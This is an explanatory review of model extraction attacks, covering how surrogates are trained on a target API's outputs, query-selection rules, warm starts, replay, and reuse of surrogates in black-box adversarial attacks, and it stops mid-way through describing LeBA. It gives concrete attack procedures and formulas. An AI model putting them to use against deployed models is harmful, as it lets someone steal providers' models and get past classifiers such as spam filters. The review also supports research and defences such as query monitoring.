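# Model extraction with reused surrogate models, and the effect of output granularity

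## What is model extraction, and what does it mean to reuse a surrogate?

Model extraction means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the answers that the model gives to queries. The original usually runs on a company's servers, and customers send it inputs and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API). They never see the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. But each answer carries a little information about that behaviour, so someone who collects enough answers can train a second model to give similar ones. The deployed model is the *target* and the copy is the *surrogate*. Many papers call the target the victim and the surrogate the substitute or the clone.

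In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on models they had set up with Amazon and BigML, which sold predictions by the query. They copied a digit classifier on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the target on every input they tested. At the lowest price Google then let model owners charge, 50 cents per thousand queries, an attack of that size would have cost about a third of a dollar. The target was a logistic regression, which is simple enough that the attackers could treat its parameters as unknowns in a system of equations and solve for them. This rarely works for deep neural networks, so the attacker has to train a surrogate, which takes far more queries.

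An attacker seldom collects all of the target model's answers at once. After the first few thousand, the attacker already has a poor but informative surrogate. It is an open question how much that early surrogate helps with the next few thousand queries, and whether this depends on how detailed each answer is.

### The procedure

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the attack into three phases: generating queries, collecting responses and training the surrogate. Comparing the surrogate with the target model then shows how well the attack worked.

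The attacker first needs inputs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers (models that assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes) and identifies four sources of inputs. Some attackers have images from the same distribution as the target's training data. Others have images of the same kind of thing from elsewhere, or unrelated images. Attackers with no real images use a second network to generate synthetic ones.

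The attacker sends inputs to the target and records the outputs. The inputs and their outputs form a *query set*, and the number of queries the attacker can make is the *query budget*. In the papers Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, budgets ranged from under 10,000 queries to more than a million.

Training works as it would with human-made labels, except that the labels come from the target. If f is the target, g is the surrogate and x₁, …, x_N are the inputs, training adjusts the weights of g to minimize the sum of L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) over all N inputs, where the loss L measures how much the two answers differ. The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture, and can start g from random weights or from a public model already trained on similar data.

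The comparison has to use fresh inputs, because a surrogate can match the target on the query set by memorising it. Tramèr and colleagues compared the models both on test data that resembled the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space.

In practice, the attacker usually repeats this sequence several times. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who use earlier answers to design more informative queries, and so need fewer queries in total.

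### Theft and reconnaissance

People copy models for different reasons, and a copy that suits one purpose may not suit another. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that performs the task, without paying for queries or for the data and computing that went into the original. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a copy that behaves like the target, to prepare a further attack on it, such as getting spam past a filter. RAND's short description of the attack, *Model Extraction*, compares such copies to "training ranges" on which an attacker can look for vulnerabilities before approaching the original.

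*Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer, and it measures success at theft. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and target give the same answer, right or wrong, and it measures success at reconnaissance. Suppose two surrogates of the same target classify the same ten photographs, each showing a cat or a dog.

| Photograph | Correct answer | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
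|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| 2 and 3 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 4 | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 5 | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| 6 to 9 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 10 | dog | cat | cat | dog |

The target is right on eight of the ten. Surrogate A repeats both of the target's mistakes and adds one of its own, so its accuracy is 70% and its fidelity is 90%. Surrogate B avoids both of those mistakes but makes a different one, so its accuracy is 90% and its fidelity is 70%. A thief should prefer B, because it is more accurate than the target. An attacker looking for images that fool the target should prefer A, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the target. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) makes the same argument with lines drawn through a scatter of points. The thief wants the line that sorts the points correctly, and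 the attacker doing reconnaissance wants the one that repeats the target's errors.

Real experiments rarely show gaps as wide as this. A good target makes few mistakes, so a surrogate that is usually right will usually agree with it. Jagielski and colleagues copied a target that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. With 250 queries their surrogate reached 87.98% accuracy and 88.79% fidelity, and with 4,000 queries 93.29% and 93.99%. (They gave the attacker the target's own training images with the labels removed, which is generous.)

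The two aims diverge on unusual inputs. In another experiment, on small images of clothing, the same researchers measured how closely a surrogate could match the target if the attacker had the target's training data and procedure. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on *adversarial examples* (inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them) and 60.2% on random inputs. Two training runs start from different random weights and process the data in a different order, so the resulting models can give different answers on inputs unlike ordinary images. Training alone is therefore unlikely to produce a functionally equivalent copy, meaning one that agrees with the target on every possible input.

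A third measure, the *transfer rate*, is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) aimed only for transfer. They chose queries to trace the boundaries at which the target changes its answer, and did not try to make the surrogate accurate. The target, hosted by a company called MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made on the surrogate. A high transfer rate is weak evidence that the surrogate could do the target's job, and Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison excludes studies that report only transfer. This matters for surrogate reuse because the closest direct tests of it come from work on adversarial examples.

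### What the target sends back

APIs differ in *output granularity*, which is how much information they return with each answer. An attacker who submits one photograph to a classifier that distinguishes four animals might receive any of the following.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Hard label | cat |
| Top few classes | cat 0.7134, lynx 0.2209 |
| Rounded scores | cat 0.7, lynx 0.2, dog 0.1, fox 0.0 |
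| Full scores | cat 0.7134, lynx 0.2209, dog 0.0561, fox 0.0096 |
| Explanation | a label or scores, plus a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer |
| Generated text | "A tabby cat asleep on a sofa" |

The numbers are *confidence scores*, the probabilities that the target assigns to the classes. A *hard label* names only the predicted class, so the attacker cannot tell whether the target gave that class nearly all of the probability or only slightly more than it gave to "lynx". Jagielski and colleagues add logits as a level beyond full scores. Logits are the raw numbers that a classifier scales into probabilities. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores along with the label. Papernot and colleagues assumed that attackers more often get only labels.

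These kinds of answer cannot all be ranked from least to most detailed. An answer that gives scores for two classes to four decimal places is more precise than one that gives scores for four classes to one decimal place, but it covers fewer classes. Explanations usually accompany a label or scores and add a different kind of information, namely which parts of the input mattered.

Generated text is even harder to place. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and some APIs return the text along with *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the model's probabilities for possible next tokens. In *From Models to Services*, a review of security research on language models sold as services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) stress that the interface determines what an attacker can observe. This may be only text, log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, or embeddings,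 which are lists of numbers that represent a passage.

### What an attacker can keep

Suppose an attacker has sent 5,000 queries to a target model, has trained a surrogate on the answers, and has another 5,000 queries left. The attacker can reuse three things: the surrogate's weights, the stored question-answer pairs, and knowledge of which inputs are worth querying. Most attacks reuse more than one of them, which makes it hard to say which one is responsible for the result.

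Keeping the weights means the next round of training continues from where the last one stopped. This is a *warm start*, as opposed to a random initialization. Attackers already do something similar when they begin from a public model. Oliynyk and colleagues note that this can give better surrogates than training from scratch, provided the public model's training data resemble the target's task. An earlier surrogate should be an even closer starting point, since its training data came from the target itself, but this is an untested conjecture.

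A surrogate can train again on stored pairs without querying the target again. *Data-free* attacks, in which a generator network invents the inputs, rely heavily on this because a network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned from the old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) describes a surrogate that trains first on newly generated inputs and then on random batches of stored pairs, and *CaBaGe* (2024) has a similar second stage that sends no queries to the target. In *MAZE* (2020), another data-free attack, the researchers compared versions with and without retraining on old pairs, and retraining raised the surrogate's accuracy by 7.3% on average. The surrogate continued from its existing weights in both versions, so the weights alone had evidently not preserved everything in the old answers. Some of the gain may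 have come from more varied inputs, because in this attack the old pairs also help keep the generator from producing inputs much like earlier ones.

In *active learning*, the attacker uses the current surrogate to choose which inputs to query: it scores a pool of candidates, the attacker sends the most promising ones to the target and retrains the surrogate, and the cycle repeats. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes this loop. A common rule is to query the inputs on which the surrogate is least certain. Knowledge of which inputs to query can also be stored outside the surrogate, in a trained generator or a list of images that proved informative. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, with a budget of 30,000 queries, public data plus active learning produced, on average, 4.70 times as much agreement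 with the target as random noise on image tasks, and 2.11 times as much on text tasks. The comparison changes both the data and the selection method, so much of the gain may come from using real images and text instead of noise.

The three are not interchangeable. An attacker who has the pairs needs only computing power to rebuild a surrogate at any time, while one who has only the weights can at best approximate the target's answers. Strictly, *surrogate reuse* means using a surrogate trained on an earlier query set when working on a new one, either as a warm start or to guide the next queries. A fair test would compare the reused surrogate with a new one trained on all the pairs, old and new. If the reused surrogate does no better, the attacker's progress came from the stored answers.

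### Neighbouring attacks

Extraction copies a model through queries and is different from theft of the weight file, though the two are easy to confuse. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) groups copying through queries under model theft, together with insider access to a company's files and side channels, which are physical traces such as timing or power use. An insider who takes the file has the target itself, so fidelity is perfect and neither queries nor a surrogate is needed. For many networks, queries cannot recover the exact weights even in principle. Jagielski and colleagues explain why with the ReLU, a very common type of artificial neuron. Multiplying everything that feeds into one such neuron by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output of the network unchanged, so no set of answers can distinguish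 the two versions.

Training-data recovery is a different attack. The attacker looks for an input that makes the model reproduce a passage from its training data, such as a person's phone number, and may succeed without copying any of the model's abilities. Zhao and colleagues, in their survey on language models, count this as a branch of model extraction, while Zhou and colleagues treat it as a breach of data confidentiality, separate from the copying of models. Zhou and colleagues' narrower use of "model extraction" suits questions about surrogates better, since recovering a memorised passage does not require a surrogate.

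*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. Companies distill their own models into smaller ones, usually with full access to the original. Extraction through an API is distillation by an outsider who sees only the model's outputs. Some AI developers have been accused of building commercial language models this way, but the accusations are contested.

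### Why providers care whether progress accumulates

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the owner of a finished surrogate can study it offline or adapt it for harmful purposes, and that the original's access controls and usage limits no longer apply. The provider therefore has influence only until the last query, much of it through pricing or a cap on how many queries an account may make.

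The effect of a daily query cap depends on whether the attacker can build on earlier batches. Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day, an attacker who had to start over with each batch would be limited to whatever surrogate 1,000 answers can produce. An attacker who keeps everything learned from earlier batches can use 30,000 answers in a month, so the cap only delays the attacker. Using several accounts together would shorten the delay.

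In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) built a monitor around the second possibility. For each user, the provider trains a small decision tree on every answer that user has received. It then measures how much the tree reduces uncertainty about the correct classes on a validation set, as a percentage of what the real model achieves. This score depends on the answers received, however slowly they came in. The provider can also pool several users' answers and search for the group that jointly knows the most. Kesarwani and colleagues worked only with decision trees, and a large neural network would be much harder to track this way.

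## How is what one batch of queries taught carried over to the next?

Most attackers who copy a neural network work in rounds. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, set out a general procedure that fits most of the attacks below:

1. Collect a few starting inputs, called seeds, and query the target on them.
2. Train a surrogate on the answers.
3. Produce or pick new inputs, usually with the surrogate's help.
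4. Query the target on the new inputs and add the answers to the stored ones.
5. Train the surrogate again on everything stored, then return to step 3 until the query budget runs out.

An attacker can reuse the surrogate in step 3, to guide the next queries, and in step 5, as a warm start. Nearly all published attacks use it in step 3, but they vary in whether they reuse it in step 5.

### Inventing new inputs

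Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker with only a hundred or so real images, so they made new inputs by altering old ones. Their rule is

Sᵨ₊₁ = {x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ Sᵨ} ∪ Sᵨ

- Sᵨ is the set of inputs in round ρ, and S₀ is the set of seeds.
- x is one input from that set. For an image, it is a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1.
- Õ(x) is the hard label that the target gave to x.
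- F is the surrogate. J_F(x) is its Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives the change in each class probability for a small change in each pixel. The square brackets pick out the row for the class Õ(x).
- sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, so every pixel gets +1 or −1 (or 0 if the slope is zero).
- λ is the step size, usually 0.1 in their experiments.
- ∪ Sᵨ means that the old inputs stay in the set.

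Suppose the target has labelled an image "7", and the surrogate's probability for "7" would rise if one pixel were brighter and another darker. The rule moves the first pixel from 0.4 to 0.5 and the second from 0.4 to 0.3. It also moves every other pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction raises that probability, and the attacker then asks the target to label the result. The reasoning is that an attacker needs more answers in directions where the target's output changes quickly. The attacker cannot see the target's slopes, so the rule uses the surrogate's instead.

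Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds become 6,400 queries after six rounds. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first σ rounds, then made new inputs by altering only κ randomly chosen ones per round. This reduces the total from n·2^ρ to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ), where n is the number of seeds and ρ is the total number of rounds. With 100 seeds, three rounds of doubling and 400 new inputs in each of the next three, the attacker sends 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. They report that this did not significantly reduce the surrogate's accuracy.

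A surrogate for the digit classifier hosted by MetaMind reached 24.86% accuracy when trained on 150 real seeds alone, 65.38% after two rounds of new inputs, and 81.20% after six. When Papernot and colleagues started instead from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, accuracy rose from 18.70% to 67.00%. These figures don't show how much the surrogate's guidance contributed, because the number of answers also grew in every round. Surrogates trained using random noise as queries failed to learn, but noise is a very weak alternative.

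Later researchers often use a different rule under the same name. Juuti and colleagues follow the slope of the surrogate's loss instead of its class probability, as do Moshruba and Parsa (2026) in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* For the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, the two slopes have opposite signs. The later version therefore pushes an image away from its label and towards a boundary, while the original formula, as printed, pushes it deeper into its class. Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds gave a better surrogate. They suggested this was because repeated steps in one direction eventually push pixels past their permitted range, but exploring both directions may also help.

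The rule works only if the surrogate keeps changing. Juuti and colleagues showed on a toy problem that when training changes the surrogate too little between rounds, new inputs overlap earlier ones and reveal nothing new about the target. In their digit experiments, agreement on random inputs stopped rising at 6,400 queries, although the attack continued to 102,400, and they suspected this overlap was the cause. To address it, they pushed each input in several small steps towards a different class chosen at random.

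### Choosing inputs from a pool

An attacker with plenty of public images or text can select inputs by active learning instead of inventing them. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker a pool of about 100,000 unlabelled photographs from the large public ImageNet collection, or about 80,000 passages from Wikipedia. The attacker uses a tenth of the allowed queries on randomly chosen inputs from this pool and trains a surrogate on the answers. Scoring the rest of the pool then requires no queries, because the surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer.

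The surrogate produces a probability for every class even when the target returns only hard labels, so all of the following selection rules work against a label-only API.

The attacker queries the inputs the surrogate is least certain about, which are those with the highest entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the surrogate's probability for class j. An image that the surrogate rates 50% cat and 50% dog has an entropy of 0.69, and one it rates 90% cat and 10% dog has an entropy of 0.33, so the attacker queries the first image before the second. Pal and colleagues also used a rule called DFAL, which selects the inputs that need the least alteration to change the surrogate's answer, because these lie close to its decision boundary. The attacker sends the target the original images, not the altered ones.

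A batch of images chosen for uncertainty may contain many near-duplicates, so the K-center rule selects for diversity. It picks the input whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of every input already queried, adds it to the queried group and repeats. Pal and colleagues also combined uncertainty with diversity by shortlisting inputs with DFAL and then choosing among them with K-center.

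In disagreement-based selection, the attacker trains several surrogates on the same answers and queries the inputs on which they differ. If three surrogates answer "cat", "dog" and "fox" for the same input, at least two must be wrong about the target's answer, even if all three are confident. *Army of Thieves* (2023) uses an ensemble (a group of models) to select queries.

Pal and colleagues compared their selection rules with random selection from the same pool. The target returned only labels. The table gives fidelity, in percent, on test images of the same kind as the target's own.

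| Target's task | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | K-center | DFAL, then K-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 91.64 | 94.64 | 95.80 | 95.40 |
| Handwritten digits | 30,000 | 97.36 | 97.38 | 97.95 | 98.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75 | 63.36 | 64.20 | 61.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.82 | 76.75 | 78.26 | 78.36 |
| Traffic signs | 10,000 | 67.72 | 67.30 | 70.89 | 70.79 |
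| Traffic signs | 30,000 | 83.84 | 85.49 | 85.93 | 86.71 |

The final surrogate in each case starts from random weights and trains on the same number of answers, so the differences come from the choice of inputs or from chance. They are mostly small, and chance alone may account for some of them. On film reviews, fidelity under random selection fell from 78.79% to 74.70% when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries, even though more data should not lower it. The gain over random selection depends heavily on the task. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 preprint of the same work, the combined rule reached 73.51% on small images of clothing with 10,000 queries, compared with 62.36% for random selection.

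Updating the surrogate more often sometimes helps. With the budget fixed at 10,000 queries, moving from 10 rounds to 20 raised the best rule's fidelity from 73.51% to 78.84% on clothing, but only from 64.20% to 64.23% on CIFAR-10.

The pool of query images matters far more than the rule for selecting from it. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 queries of random noise gave 10.62% fidelity, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Randomly chosen photographs gave 76.82% with less than a third as many queries, and the best selection rule added only 1.54 points. This fits the objection in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) that reported extraction success mostly reflects the data the attacker already had.

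An attacker may not need to learn from one batch before choosing the next. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, chose all their queries in one pass by comparing the names of ImageNet classes with those of the target's classes. With 100,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, their surrogate reached 94.37% accuracy, against 90.66% for Marich, an active-learning attack, in less than half the running time. They also changed how the surrogate trains, so the result can't be credited to query selection alone, but it shows that an attacker can do well without using an earlier surrogate to choose queries.

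### New weights or old ones

Attackers also have to decide where each round of training starts.

| Attack | Weights at the start of each round | Answers used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Fresh | All so far |
| Pal and colleagues | Fresh | All so far |
| Juuti and colleagues | Apparently the previous round's | All so far |
| Moshruba and Parsa | The previous round's | All so far |

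The entry for Juuti and colleagues is based on their pseudocode, which initializes the surrogate once, before the loop. Moshruba and Parsa state that they initialize once and continue training, but they reset the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) in each round. One of their attacks is named after Papernot, although Papernot and colleagues retrained from scratch. Two papers can therefore report results for what looks like the same attack but treat the old weights differently.

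Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that keeping the old weights can produce a worse model than training from scratch. They split a set of labelled images randomly into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it stopped improving, and then continued training it on both halves together. For comparison, they trained a freshly initialized network on both halves from the beginning. Both networks fitted the full training data equally well. The table gives their accuracy in percent on images held back from training.

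| Model and images | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Three-layer network, house numbers | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

(ResNet-18 is a widely used image network with 18 layers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The accuracies are low partly because Ash and Adams left out standard training aids such as randomly cropped images.)

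The starting point does little harm to logistic regression because its loss has a single lowest point, which training approaches from anywhere. A deep network can fit its training data in many ways, some of which work better than others on new images, and the starting point affects which one training finds.

Another of Ash and Adams's experiments looks more like an extraction loop. They gave a ResNet-18 new images in batches of 1,000 and, after each batch, trained it on everything received so far. The warm-started network trained much faster, but as more batches arrived, its accuracy fell further behind that of a network retrained from scratch. Stopping the first round early did not help, since even a few passes through the first half of the data lowered the final accuracy somewhat. Across many batch sizes and learning rates, some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but they took about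 as long to train, and their final weights barely resembled their starting weights.

Ash and Adams suggest an explanation. A network that has already fitted the old examples makes almost no error on them, so they produce much smaller gradients (the values used to update the weights) than new examples do. The new data then dominate the early part of training, which doesn't happen when a fresh network trains on the old and new data together.

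Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight θ before each new round:

θ_new = c · θ_old + p

Here c is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a small amount of random noise. Shrinking makes the network less confident while mostly preserving its answers. For example, a simple three-layer network with raw scores of 5 for cat and 3 for dog is 88% confident in "cat". With c = 0.6, shrinking all three layers multiplies the scores by 0.6³, or 0.216, and confidence falls to 61%. The answer is still "cat", but the old examples produce sizeable gradients again. In the experiment with batches of 1,000, shrinking with c = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as a fresh start and much faster training. This result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

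How far this applies to extraction is uncertain. Ash and Adams measured accuracy on human labels, not fidelity to a target. They also drew old and new images at random from one collection, whereas an attacker's later queries usually differ from the earlier ones because the surrogate helped to choose them. When Ash and Adams trained a network on one collection and then on another, the old weights often helped if the second collection was small and hurt if it was large. A warm start might therefore help an attacker in the first few rounds and hurt later, but nobody seems to have tested this on a surrogate.

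A warm start saves computing time but not queries, so an attacker limited mainly by a query budget has little need for one. Ash and Adams note that retraining from scratch seems to be common practice in active learning with deep networks, where labels are also scarce.

### Forgetting and replay

The warm-start penalty appears even when all the old data stay in the training set. If the attacker discards the old answers, the surrogate can also suffer catastrophic forgetting, which is usually a worse problem and one that data-free attacks have to guard against. Training then measures error only on the new inputs. Because many of the same weights determine the surrogate's outputs on both old and new inputs, adjusting them to fit the new answers can undo the fit to the old ones.

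Those attacks are especially prone to forgetting because their generator is trained to produce inputs on which surrogate and target disagree. Once the surrogate has learned one kind of input, the generator shifts to another, and the first kind disappears from training. Retraining on stored pairs, known as *replay*, brings it back by including the error on a sample of old inputs in the loss. In MAZE, replay raised accuracy even though the surrogate's weights were never reset.

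*Continual Learning From a Stream of APIs* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a harder case, in which one surrogate learns from several target models in turn. The targets perform different tasks and may have different architectures, and the surrogate must learn each new task without losing the earlier ones. For each target, two generators produce images on which the surrogate and the target disagree. The surrogate then trains on the target's outputs for those images, starting from its current weights. It also replays a small set of stored examples from earlier targets, and an extra loss term, based on a measure of similarity between networks, discourages changes that would erase earlier tasks.

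On handwritten digits and house numbers, Yang and colleagues' surrogate performed about as well as a network trained on the same tasks in sequence with the original data. On three harder datasets, they let the memory hold a small amount of real data, and the surrogate reached 97% of the comparison network's performance on CIFAR-10, 75% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on MiniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Because both networks learned their tasks in sequence, these figures don't measure how much either one forgot. Forgetting should be milder when an attacker returns to the same target, because the old and new answers come from one model and never contradict each other.

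Replay and warm starts can work together. *Accelerating Batch Active Learning Using Continual Learning Techniques* (2023) treats each round of active learning as a new task, keeps the old weights to speed up training and replays earlier examples to prevent forgetting. According to the paper, Ash and Adams did not consider this combination.

Most attackers have little reason to discard answers. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes, so 30,000 of them fit in about 92 megabytes. Some data-free attacks send 20 million queries, but even those images would fit in about 61 gigabytes. Training on all of them in every round is a greater burden than storing them, and replaying a sample avoids it.

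Stored answers can carry errors forward, however. Moshruba and Parsa attacked spiking neural networks, which compute with discrete pulses. In their experiments, the networks encoded each input with some randomness, so the same image could receive different labels when queried again. An attacker who stores a label that happens to be wrong trains on it in every later round. Querying each image five times and keeping the most common label removed much of this noise, but a budget of 102,400 queries then covered only 20,480 different images.

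### Two query sets and three policies

A small example shows what the weights and the data each preserve. Suppose a spam filter gives an email 4 points for each link and 1 point for each exclamation mark. The attacker knows that the score is a weighted sum of the two counts, but not what the weights are. The surrogate starts with both weights at 0, and gradient descent adjusts them in small steps that reduce the squared error until the surrogate fits its data.

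The first query set contains one email with one link and no exclamation marks. The target returns 4. Only the link weight affects the output for this email, so training moves the surrogate's weights from (0, 0) to (4, 0).

The second query set contains one email with one link and one exclamation mark. The target returns 5, while the surrogate would have returned 4. The attacker can now follow any of three policies, and the table also has a fourth row for an attacker who keeps nothing. The last column shows the result of testing the surrogate on an email with no links and one exclamation mark, which the attacker never sent.

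| What the attacker keeps | Final weights | First email (target: 4) | Second email (target: 5) | New email (target: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | (4.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Data only | (4, 1) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Weights and data | (4, 1) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Nothing | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

When only the weights carry over, the surrogate's answer for the second email is one point too low. Both features appear in that email, so training divides the correction equally between them. This fixes the second answer but introduces an error in the first, which had been exact. The old weights still help, because the surrogate ends up closer to the target than one trained on the second email alone.

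An attacker who keeps the old data has two equations in two unknowns, and only the weights (4, 1) satisfy both. If the attacker also keeps the old weights, training starts closer to the solution, at (4, 0) instead of (0, 0), but reaches the same surrogate. In a deep network, many sets of weights fit the same answers, so training from the old weights can produce a different surrogate than training from scratch, and it may be worse.

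## Does a surrogate trained on one set of inputs help with a new set?

Training a surrogate on the target's outputs for one set of images sometimes reduces the number of queries an attacker needs to find adversarial examples for new images, and sometimes increases it. Two experiments, one in 2019 and one in 2020, tested this directly. Neither measured how faithfully the surrogate copies the target, so they provide only indirect evidence about model theft.

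In both experiments, the attacker starts with an image that the target classifies correctly and looks for an adversarial version of it. One method is to query the target on slightly altered versions, keep the changes that lower its score for the correct class, and repeat. This can take thousands of queries. Another is to make an adversarial example on a local model and try it on the target, which takes one query but often fails. Both experiments combine the two methods. Each search produces many images paired with the target's outputs, and the attacker can train the local model on these before attacking the next image.

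### Training on leftovers from earlier searches

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) began with groups of local models built for the same task as the target but never trained on its outputs. They attacked 1,000 images with two search methods, NES and AutoZOOM, which estimate the target's gradients from its confidence scores. They kept the images each search moved to, because these approach the target's decision boundary, and discarded the random variations used to estimate gradients.

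They added the kept images, with the target's labels, to a training set that initially held only the 1,000 starting images and their correct labels. They then trained the local models further on this set, which they call tuning, after every 50 starting images for MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) and every 100 for CIFAR-10.

To test whether tuning helped on new images, they made adversarial examples from 1,000 unseen images, using the local models before and after tuning, and measured the transfer rate. An example counted only if the target model classified it as the class it had ranked least likely for the original image. On MNIST, tuning raised the transfer rate from 60.6% to 77.9% with data left over from NES attacks and to 64.4% with data from AutoZOOM attacks. On CIFAR-10, tuning lowered the rate from 65.6% to 33.4% with the NES data and to 8.6% with the AutoZOOM data.

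In those runs, each search started from the original image. Suya and colleagues then ran the full attack, which first tries an adversarial example made on the local models and, if that fails, starts the search from that example. The table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example found. "Robust" targets are models trained to resist adversarial examples, and for these any wrong answer counted as a success.

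| Target | Search method | Queries, untuned | Queries, tuned | Transfer rate, untuned | Transfer rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | AutoZOOM | 282 | 194 | 60.6% | 74.7% |
| MNIST, normal | NES | 1,000 | 671 | 60.6% | 76.9% |
| MNIST, robust | AutoZOOM | 49,776 | 42,755 | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| MNIST, robust | NES | 69,275 | 51,429 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | AutoZOOM | 276 | 459 | 65.6% | 19.7% |
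| CIFAR-10, normal | NES | 340 | 427 | 65.6% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | AutoZOOM | 2,532 | 2,564 | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | NES | 7,317 | 7,303 | 9.4% | 10.7% |

Tuning reduced the average number of queries on MNIST by 14% to 33%. On the normal CIFAR-10 target, it increased the average by 66% with AutoZOOM and 26% with NES, and on the robust target it made almost no difference. The averages cover the whole run, including the first 50 or 100 images, which the researchers attacked before any tuning.

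Having a local model mattered more than tuning it. On the normal MNIST target, AutoZOOM needed 1,610 queries per adversarial example without a local model, 282 with untuned local models and 194 with tuned ones. On CIFAR-10 it needed 1,203 without a local model and 276 with untuned ones. Tuning increased that to 459, which was still far fewer than without a local model. One reason is that an adversarial example that fails to transfer is still usually a better starting point for a search than the original image.

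On the robust MNIST target, the local models also became harder to fool after tuning on query results left over from NES attacks. The share of attacks that fooled all of them fell from 96.6% to 25.2%, apparently because they gained some of the target's robustness from its outputs.

Suya and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why tuning failed on CIFAR-10. They suspect that the images left over from a search are too similar to its starting image to train a good model. They also cite earlier findings that MNIST models learn well from unusual examples, while CIFAR-10 models learn better from typical ones. They suggest mixing in normal images or leaving some local models untuned, but tested neither.

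Forgetting is another possible cause, since the tuning set held only 1,000 ordinary images, probably far fewer than the local models were originally trained on. But the MNIST models had the same disadvantage and still improved, so forgetting could be the main cause only if digits are much harder to forget.

### Training on the target's slopes

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (not the Yang and colleagues who studied streams of APIs) had more success with a different way of training in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020). Their local model was a ResNet-152, a large public image network pretrained on ImageNet. They used it to make complete adversarial examples and to decide which pixels to change during a search. They call the attack SimBA++ when the local model stays fixed, and LeBA when they also train it on the target's outputs.

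LeBA records what happens to the target's output when the attacker makes a small change to an image. Let x be the image before the change and x′ the image after it, and let p and p′ be the target's probabilities for the correct class on each. For a small change,

log p′ − log p ≈ g_v · (x′ − x)

Here g_v is the list of the target's slopes, one for each pixel, and the dot means that each slope is multiplied by the change in its pixel and the results are added up. The attacker cannot see g_v, but the two probabilities show how steep the target is in the direction of the change. The *backward loss* compares this with the surrogate's own slopes, g_s:

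L_B = [g_s · (x′ − x) − γ(log p′ − log p)]²

The factor γ allows for the surrogate's slopes being generally larger or smaller than the target's, and LeBA adjusts it as the attack proceeds. The *forward loss* compares the probabilities themselves:

L_F = (s − p)²

where s is the surrogate's probability for the correct class on x. After every 24 recorded changes, LeBA averages both losses over them and trains the surrogate to minimize L_B + 0.01 · L_F.

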